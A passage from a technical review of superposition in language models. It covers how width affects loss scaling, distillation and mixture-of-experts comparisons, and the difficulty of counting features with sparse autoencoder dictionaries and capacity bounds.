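Even a perfect fit would be little evidence about training, because random directions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m. Departures from 1/m are more informative, and some are large. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors for input and output, and their average squared cosine, calculated from the cosines Luisto reported, is about 0.076, or 58 times 1/768. Most of this average comes from a component that the vectors share, which a wider model could also have.

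### From overlap to the loss curve

Liu and colleagues also claim, more ambitiously, that superposition helps explain why larger models have a lower loss. They start from the toy autoencoder, where interference adds an error proportional to the squared overlaps between features. The squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the loss from interference should fall as 1/m.

A network without superposition behaves differently. It represents the m most common features and ignores the rest, so its loss depends on how often the ignored ones occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as

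1/m^(α − 1)

Liu and colleagues tested both cases by changing the weight decay in the toy model to control the amount of superposition without changing the data. With little superposition, the loss exponent followed α − 1. With strong superposition, it stayed near 1 over a wide range of frequencies and rose to about 2(α − 1) only when common features dominated.

The loss curve is a reasonable test for strong superposition. Token frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with an exponent α close to 1, so the loss of a network that used its dimensions only for the most common tokens should fall very slowly as width increases. Under strong superposition, the part of the loss that depends on width should halve each time the width doubles.

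To test this, they measured the loss of the four model families on four text collections and fitted

loss = C/m^a + offset

with the same C and a throughout, and a separate offset for each of the 16 combinations of family and text. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on Chinchilla, a set of models that Google DeepMind trained to study scaling, they derived 0.88 ± 0.06.

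These exponents are much closer to 1 than to 0, which counts against the version of the toy model without superposition. But other mechanisms also predict 1/m scaling. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier theory in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent noise, so averaging over more of them reduces the error. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs.

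Depth is a more immediate problem, because larger models usually have more layers as well. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, try to separate the two with the formula

loss = A/t^(1/3) + B/m + C/ℓ + L₀

where t is training time adjusted for the learning rate, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. They attribute the width term to superposition and the depth term to averaging over layers that do similar things.

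Liu and Gore's formula shows how an exponent near 1 could reflect a mixture of width and depth effects. In the Chinchilla family, the number of parameters grows roughly as m^2.52, where m is width. It is also roughly proportional to m²ℓ, so the depth ℓ grows as about m^0.52. According to Liu and Gore, width contributes twice as much loss as depth when a model has the best shape for its size. A curve fitted to width alone would then have an exponent of about (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.52)/3, or 0.84, which is within the error of the Chinchilla estimate. The estimate is therefore compatible both with a pure width effect and with depth accounting for a third of the size-dependent loss.

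Liu and Gore's fits to the Chinchilla data support all three terms, but they fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. They consider the evidence on width and depth from Pythia less conclusive because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements of the output matrix support one interpretation of it but do not show what makes the loss fall across the network. I expect most features other than tokens to appear in the intermediate layers, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

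### Partial and full representation

Toy models also suggest how representations might change as a model becomes wide enough to represent all its features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained autoencoders of many widths on 10,000 equally common artificial features, with an average of 50 present at a time. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As the width increased, more features had directions of substantial length, until all 10,000 did.

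The switch follows from comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width, while representing it causes interference that shrinks as the network gets wider. With n features, of which k are active on average, the costs balance at a critical width of roughly

k ln(n/k)

multiplied by a constant that depends on how much the features vary in strength. For this experiment, the expression without the constant is about 265. Below the critical width, the loss falls slowly as the network widens. Well above it, the loss falls as 1/m.

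With the features held fixed, the number of features represented per dimension rose as the network widened, peaked near the critical width, and then fell, so extra width did not always reduce superposition. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The total number of features enters the formula only through a logarithm, so adding many rare ones hardly changes the width a network needs. When some features were more common than others, the common ones got directions first and the critical width increased.

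All of these results come from toy networks with independent features. Guo and colleagues note that some agree with observations in language models, but they leave tests with sparse autoencoders for later work.

### Narrower copies of one language model

A distillation experiment comes closer to varying width alone in a language model. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) used Pythia-410M as the teacher for five students with 24 layers each but different widths. Each student's loss leveled off at a floor, which the paper compared with a prediction based on how many of the teacher's features would not fit in the student.

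To make the prediction, they fitted a dictionary of 32,768 latents to the teacher and ranked the latents by their average squared activation. They assumed that a student keeps as many of the highest-ranked latents as its width can hold and loses the rest. The last column of the table shows the predicted loss, scaled to match the measurements.

| Student width | Loss floor (nats per token) | Excess over the equal-width student | Predicted excess |
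|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

The student as wide as the teacher still has a floor of 0.586, so narrowness can't explain that part. The prediction matches the order and general shape of the rest (R² of 0.993) but falls too fast at larger widths. A power law that doesn't involve features fits slightly better (0.998), with one more adjustable parameter. Its exponent is 0.47, well below the 1 that Liu and colleagues predict for strong superposition. In the toy model, slow improvement would make sense if the students were below their critical width.

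Sarkar and Deka put that width at 1,065, just above the teacher's 1,024, and take this as confirmation that the teacher uses superposition. But their formula is equivalent to k ln(n/k), where n is the number of latents in use (28,665) and k is the average number active (218). The sparsity penalty largely determines k. A stronger penalty that left an average of 100 latents active would give a critical width of 566 for the same model, so the comparison with 1,024 depends on how they trained the dictionary.

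The narrowest student has 18 million parameters and the widest has 405 million, so a narrow student is worse at computing features as well as at storing them. Linear probes for six broad properties, including French, legal text and sports, worked almost as well in the narrowest student as in the teacher. Sarkar and Deka infer that the loss comes from thousands of finer features, but they did not check whether individual latents disappear in the order they predict.

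### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides neurons into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of these groups for each token. It can therefore have many more neurons than a dense model for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared dense and mixture-of-experts networks using toy autoencoders with 100 features. The dense network had 20 dimensions, and the others divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension, approaching one. Features in different experts did not interfere with each other. However, the dense network had a lower reconstruction error, so its extra superposition was useful. The gap in error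 narrowed as the number of experts grew.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained sparse probes for 58 concepts in 12 language models. They compared dense models with mixture-of-experts models that use a similar number of parameters per token. Probes scored higher on the mixture-of-experts models in nearly every comparison, and the gap was largest when the probe could use only one neuron. Probes scored lower on Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

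Total parameter count doesn't seem to explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, even though the two have about the same number of parameters and OLMoE-1B-7B uses only a seventh of its parameters on each token.

However, the probing method favors the mixture-of-experts models, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. If 95% of those tokens are positive examples, a probe that always predicts positive gets an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. The reply to the Goodfire audit raised the same concern about routers.

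The study also reports the score of the best expert in the best layer, which gives a mixture-of-experts model many more chances to score well. With 6% of experts in use, an average expert receives about 300 of the 5,000 tokens for a concept, and about 75 of those are for testing. Some experts will do well on such a small sample by luck. A fairer test would choose the expert on one set of tokens, score it on another, and compare the neuron with a probe whose only input is which expert the router chose.

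Even with those corrections, the scores would not show what else each neuron does. The 2022 prediction therefore has support from toy models and suggestive evidence from language models, but nobody has compared how many features the two kinds of model represent per neuron.

### What else changes with width

Some existing models already allow cleaner comparisons. The Pythia models all trained for the same number of steps on the same data in the same order, and a few pairs differ mainly in width or mainly in depth:

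| Pair | Width | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M and 1.4B | 1,024 and 2,048 | 24 in both |
| Pythia-2.8B and 6.9B | 2,560 and 4,096 | 32 in both |
| Pythia-1B and 1.4B | 2,048 in both | 16 and 24 |

In the Farseer models, which Liu and Gore also examined, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no analysis of their losses can separate the effects of width and depth.

After the same number of training steps, a large model may be further than a small one from the lowest loss it could reach, and its rarer features may still be forming. Liu and Gore correct for this by extrapolating each Pythia model's loss to the end of training before comparing widths. No similar correction exists for feature counts or the angles between features.

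The measured number of features per dimension can reflect the chosen dictionary size rather than the model. Researchers often make a dictionary a fixed multiple of the model's width, such as the factor of 32 that Sarkar and Deka used. If nearly all the latents stay in use, every model then appears to have about 32 features per dimension, whereas with a dictionary of fixed size, the ratio has to fall as models get wider.

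The counts of latents that reappear across training runs have the same weakness. Pythia-160M had 18 such latents per dimension and the much wider Llama 3 8B had 10. This is weak evidence that wider models use less superposition, because the Pythia dictionary also had more latents per dimension in total (43, against 32 for Llama), and the models differ in depth, training data and much else.

A better comparison would take a pair of Pythia models of equal depth and enlarge each model's dictionary until the number of reappearing latents stopped growing. If that number more than doubled between widths of 1,024 and 2,048, the number of features would have grown faster than the width. Measuring how many latents are active at once, and how much they overlap, would show whether interference had also increased.

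## Estimating how many features a model represents

Comparing models by their features per dimension requires a way to count the features in one model, and nobody has a reliable one yet. It doesn't help that "the number of features" can mean at least four things:

- the number a layer *could* hold, which is its capacity
- the number it *does* hold after training
- the number it can hold *readably at once*, meaning how many can be present on the same token before interference spoils the readings
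- the number of latents in a dictionary fitted to the layer

The superposition hypothesis is about the number of features a model represents, which nobody can measure directly. Other quantities are easier to calculate or look up, so they are often used in its place. Even "capacity" is ambiguous, and Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that appear in discussions of it.

### Counting what a model knows

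One way to estimate the number of features in a trained model is to count the things it can recognize. Gurnee and colleagues used this reasoning to suggest that GPT-3 can recognize more people than it has neurons, of which there are about five million. Far fewer features would be enough to outnumber the neurons in a single layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 49,152 neurons each, and its residual stream has 12,288 dimensions. If one layer recognized 50,000 people and had a separate feature for each, it would have more features than neurons, and the residual stream would have about four times as many features as dimensions.

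The assumption that each person needs a separate feature is weak. Twenty-three yes-or-no properties have about 8.4 million possible combinations, enough to give each of five million people a different pattern. Suppose each property has its own perpendicular direction and a value of 1 or −1. A neuron can then detect a particular person by multiplying each of the 23 values by that person's value for the same property and adding the results. The sum is 23 for that person and at most 21 for anyone else. This scheme distinguishes millions of people with 23 features in 23 dimensions, so it involves no superposition.

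Real properties, such as profession and country, would divide people less efficiently, but a combination of them could still identify a person. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

The first drawback of such a code is that it can't represent two people in the same vector. If their patterns differ in 12 of the 23 properties, those 12 values cancel, and 2,048 different pairs would produce the same sum. This may not matter much in a language model, which can represent different people at different token positions.

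The second drawback is more serious. A person's birthday can't be worked out by adding up the effects of profession, country and century, so some later neurons have to respond to the combination. The code lets the model store the name in fewer dimensions, but the layer that looks up the birthday still has to distinguish millions of combinations.

Bricken and colleagues make a similar argument about the word "the". Their larger dictionaries contain hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. If the model instead had one feature for "the" and another for physics, its prediction would have to be the sum of what usually follows "the" and what usually occurs in physics. Suppose the first feature adds 2 to the score of "Lagrangian" and the second adds 3. If the model adds 7 when both are present, something in it must respond to the combination. Bricken and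 colleagues think that models respond to such combinations to some extent, because this allows sharper predictions. They also acknowledge that the sparsity penalty favors latents for combinations whether or not the model has matching features.

One reasonable rule is to count a combination as a separate feature if its effect on later layers differs from the sum of its parts' effects. By this rule, the number of people a model can answer questions about is only a rough guide to its number of features, because many names may be represented partly as combinations of other features, and many features, such as those for grammar and formatting, do not represent facts.

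### Counting live latents

Dictionaries give a second kind of estimate. Templeton and colleagues fitted three to the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The live count in the third column may leave out some very rare features, because some of the latents counted as dead may represent them. The researchers called a latent dead if it was inactive on a sample of ten million tokens. A working latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of being counted as dead.

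A count of live latents can also include the same direction many times. In a replication published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda fitted a dictionary to another one-layer model. None of the dictionary's latents were dead, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them were active together. The direction also appeared with other random seeds, so it reflects something in the model, but counting live latents would include it once for every copy.

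### Which concepts have a latent

Templeton and colleagues also started with concepts within the model's knowledge and looked for the corresponding latents. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. The model then wrote a description of each latent, and a human rater decided whether any description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

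Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. This is good evidence that the dictionary doesn't cover everything the model has learned, but weaker evidence that it is missing features, because the model might represent the other boroughs as combinations of other features.

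The researchers then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Concepts whose names occurred more often in text were much more likely to have their own latent. Common elements almost always had one, while rare elements usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is slightly below one in 12 million.

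Templeton and colleagues conclude that finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents. Nobody is likely to train a dictionary that large soon. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a million latents for a 10,000-dimensional layer would need about 20 billion parameters, so a billion latents would need about 20 trillion. Most of those latents would also appear dead in a test on ten million tokens, because they would not activate on any of them.

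Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common item in many collections has a frequency proportional to 1/n, might explain this pattern. If a dictionary with N latents covers the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/N, as observed. Templeton and colleagues offer this connection only as speculation. If they are right, the pattern comes from the text and the dictionary method, and it would look the same whether the model had 20 million features or 20 billion. Only a dictionary large enough to run out of features would reveal the difference, for example because further latents stopped covering new concepts. Dictionaries with up to 12 million live latents show no sign of this.

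It is also unclear whether a rare element lacks a latent because the model never formed a feature for it or because the dictionary saw too few examples. The text used to fit the dictionaries closely resembled the model's training text, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. Fitting a dictionary to text that mentions the rare elements often could separate these explanations. If latents for those elements then appeared, the model must have had something for them to match.

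Templeton and colleagues do not estimate the total number of features. They think it quite likely that they have found orders of magnitude fewer features than the layer contains, and they aren't sure that "all the features" is the right way to think about it. Adding up counts from different layers would count many features more than once, since the residual stream carries them through several layers. They also suspect that models spread some features across layers, so that part of a feature may appear only after the layer under study.

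### What the reconstruction error can't tell us

The three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. We could perhaps use the remaining variance to estimate how many features are missing. Suppose that all features are equally strong when present, that their directions are nearly perpendicular, and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law. Each feature's share of the variance is then roughly proportional to its frequency. If the 12 million most common features explain 65% of the variance, there are about 100 billion features in total.

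But this number depends almost entirely on the assumed frequencies. If they fall off slightly faster, as 1/n^1.1 instead of 1/n, the 12 million most common features explain 81% of the variance even if there are infinitely many features. Missing features could then account for only about half of the error.

Other things certainly contribute to the error. The sparsity penalty makes a dictionary underestimate the activity of its latents, and Templeton and colleagues believe this does significant harm. If a dictionary underestimated all activity by 20%, it would miss 4% of the variance even if it contained every feature. Some of the error may also come from structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions. The error affects the model's performance, as OpenAI's tests with GPT-4 showed, but it can't be converted into a number of features.

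### Why the count keeps growing

A latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, which Bricken and colleagues call *feature splitting*. Their dictionary with 512 latents has one latent for base64, the one with 4,096 has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

One of the three latents responds mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The difference between letters and digits matters even in nearly random text because the tokenizer merges neighboring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. Accordingly, the digit latent supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. In this case, the larger dictionary separated patterns that the model distinguishes and the smaller dictionary had combined.

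Other splits may reveal no new features. In the example with ten colors and ten shapes, a larger dictionary tends to replace the 20 features with their 100 combinations, though the model hasn't changed. Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing through dictionaries of increasing size and found that latents both split and merged from one size to the next. The splits therefore don't form a strict hierarchy, and a larger dictionary can regroup what the latents represent as well as divide it more finely.

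Splitting could account for much of the growth in the Claude dictionaries. The number of latents for San Francisco rose from 1 to 11, while the total number of live latents rose by a factor of 11.4. If every latent had split at that rate, the largest dictionary would cover hardly any concepts that the smallest one didn't. At least some of the added latents do represent new concepts, because the two larger dictionaries have latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. But nobody has published the overall proportion of new concepts to splits.

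A curved feature can absorb latents without limit. The earlier example of the time of year, represented as a circle, needed 52 evenly spaced latents to leave 0.12% of its variance unexplained. In general, N latents leave a share of about

π² / (3N²)

so cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many latents. For a surface it takes 100 times as many, and for a three-dimensional shape 1,000 times.

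The number of latents a dictionary uses for the circle depends on how much those latents could reduce the error elsewhere. Suppose the circle is present on 1% of tokens, and training puts each latent wherever it reduces the error most. Each latent could instead represent a new feature that is as strong as the circle and as rare as the rarest concepts the dictionary covers. The best number of latents for the circle is then about 41 in a dictionary with a million live latents, and about 93 in one with 12 million. The larger dictionary therefore has more than twice as many latents for the same two-dimensional feature of the model.

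Bricken and colleagues offer two explanations for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several. They conjecture that there may be an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, which a large enough dictionary would recover. In that case, splitting should eventually stop. A smaller dictionary would still give a useful summary, with one latent for each cluster, so the exact size would matter less than it might seem. The other explanation is that some features are continuous, and no finite list of directions describes them uniquely. Bricken and colleagues write that finding the correct number of features "may not be well-posed" in some versions of the theory.

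Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers and found a median correlation of 0.72 between a latent and its closest match in the other transformer's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Where the match was poor, the transformers may have learned different features, or the dictionaries may have split the same features differently. Only a difference in what the transformers learned would affect the number of features.

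### Effective counts

Since a dictionary can contain many latents that are hardly ever active, one might prefer a count that gives them less weight. Entropy provides one. Let qᵢ be the share of all latent activity that belongs to latent i. The effective count is

exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

The effective number of latents equals 20 if 20 latents are equally active and the rest are inactive. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat.

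An effective count can be far below the number of live latents. If latent activity followed Zipf's law, the effective count would be about 44,000 for 12 million latents and about 11,000 for one million. The larger dictionary would have 12 times as many latents but only four times the effective count, because most of the additional latents would very rarely be active.

This makes the measure less sensitive to the size of the dictionary, but it doesn't solve the problem of splitting. With ten equally common colors and ten equally common shapes, the effective count is 20 for a dictionary of separate properties and 100 for a dictionary of combinations. The effective count also gives little weight to rare features, which should be the easiest to keep in superposition. It depends on the text too, so the same dictionary would have different effective counts on novels and on computer code. An effective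 count above the number of dimensions shows that more latents than dimensions are in regular use, but those latents may not be separate features.

### How many features could fit

Capacity theory avoids these problems because it doesn't require identifying any features. It describes how wide a layer must be to hold n features when up to k are present at once. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, the required width grows almost as k² for a linear readout and as k log(n/k) for sparse recovery, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains the vector.

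For a million features with 100 present at a time, k² is 10,000 and k ln(n/k) is about 920. Both numbers ignore constant factors, and the first also ignores logarithms. The second number reflects the information needed to specify which 100 of the million features are present, about 1,470 bits. A good enough decoder needs little more than this information from the vector, whereas a linear readout also needs the interference to stay small for each feature separately.

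The same expressions roughly estimate how many features can be read at once. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, k² equals 4,096 at k = 64 features, and k ln(n/k) equals it at about k = 545.

The growth is quadratic because Garg and colleagues require the readout to work for every possible set of k features, including the set whose overlaps with a given probe all have the same sign. Typical overlaps of 1/√m then add up to k/√m, and keeping this below a fixed tolerance requires m to grow as k². In a typical set, the overlaps partly cancel and add up to only about √(k/m), as in the earlier calculation with 50 active features, so m only needs to grow in proportion to k.

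Vompa (2026) proved a theorem for this second case in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. For random feature directions and a set of k features chosen in advance, a linear readout needs a width of only about k log n to be correct with high probability. Both proofs give explicit constants, so they can be compared on the same example, allowing readings to be off by up to 0.5.

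| Requirement on the linear readout | Sufficient width | For k = 100 and n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Works for every set of k features | (4k²/0.5²) ln n | 2.2 million |
| Fails on a given set with probability below 1% | (2k/0.5²) ln(200n) | 15,300 |

The first width is more than twice the million dimensions needed to give each feature its own, so the strict guarantee doesn't allow any superposition in this example. The main lower bound, which shows that nearly quadratic growth is unavoidable, doesn't apply here either. At a tolerance of 0.5, it starts to apply at about 20 million features. The comparison of 10,000 with 920 shows how the two requirements grow, but not the width that a real model would need.

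Vompa's result is closer to the situation in a language model, since the features present in ordinary text aren't chosen to be the worst possible set. But it still requires all million features to be read correctly at once. In 4,096 dimensions, with 100 features present and a threshold of 0.5, a linear readout would detect nearly all of the present features but also wrongly detect about 690 absent ones. Whether that many errors is tolerable depends on how many of the million features the next layer reads.

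Sparse recovery would do better than a linear readout, but it isn't clear that a model can use it. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and a nonlinearity such as ReLU to a linear readout doesn't substantially change their bound, so one MLP layer can't easily get around it. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative recovery over several layers, and suggests that language models could therefore hold features more densely than a standard SAE can read. If so, dictionaries would miss some features even with unlimited latents. However, the proof only covers what the architecture can do, and doesn't show that any trained language model works this way.

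### Capacity is not use

Capacity can also be so large that it tells us nothing. Guha estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions language models have room for, using the overlap between token embeddings as a guide to how much overlap they tolerate. The result is extremely sensitive to that tolerance. The argument that Garg and colleagues use for random directions guarantees room for about

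exp(mε²/4)

directions in m dimensions with every overlap below ε. For 4,096 dimensions, this is about 28,000 directions if ε is 0.1, ten billion if it is 0.15, and 6 × 10¹⁷ if it is 0.2. A small error in the tolerance therefore changes the answer by many orders of magnitude. An untrained model of the same width has exactly the same room.

A trained model can also use only the features that its later layers read. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer has just one linear probe per neuron. Each MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B therefore has 14,336 probes, although one probe can combine several features, and attention heads and later layers also read from the residual stream. If the residual stream held a million perfectly readable features, most of them would have no dedicated neuron in the next layer.
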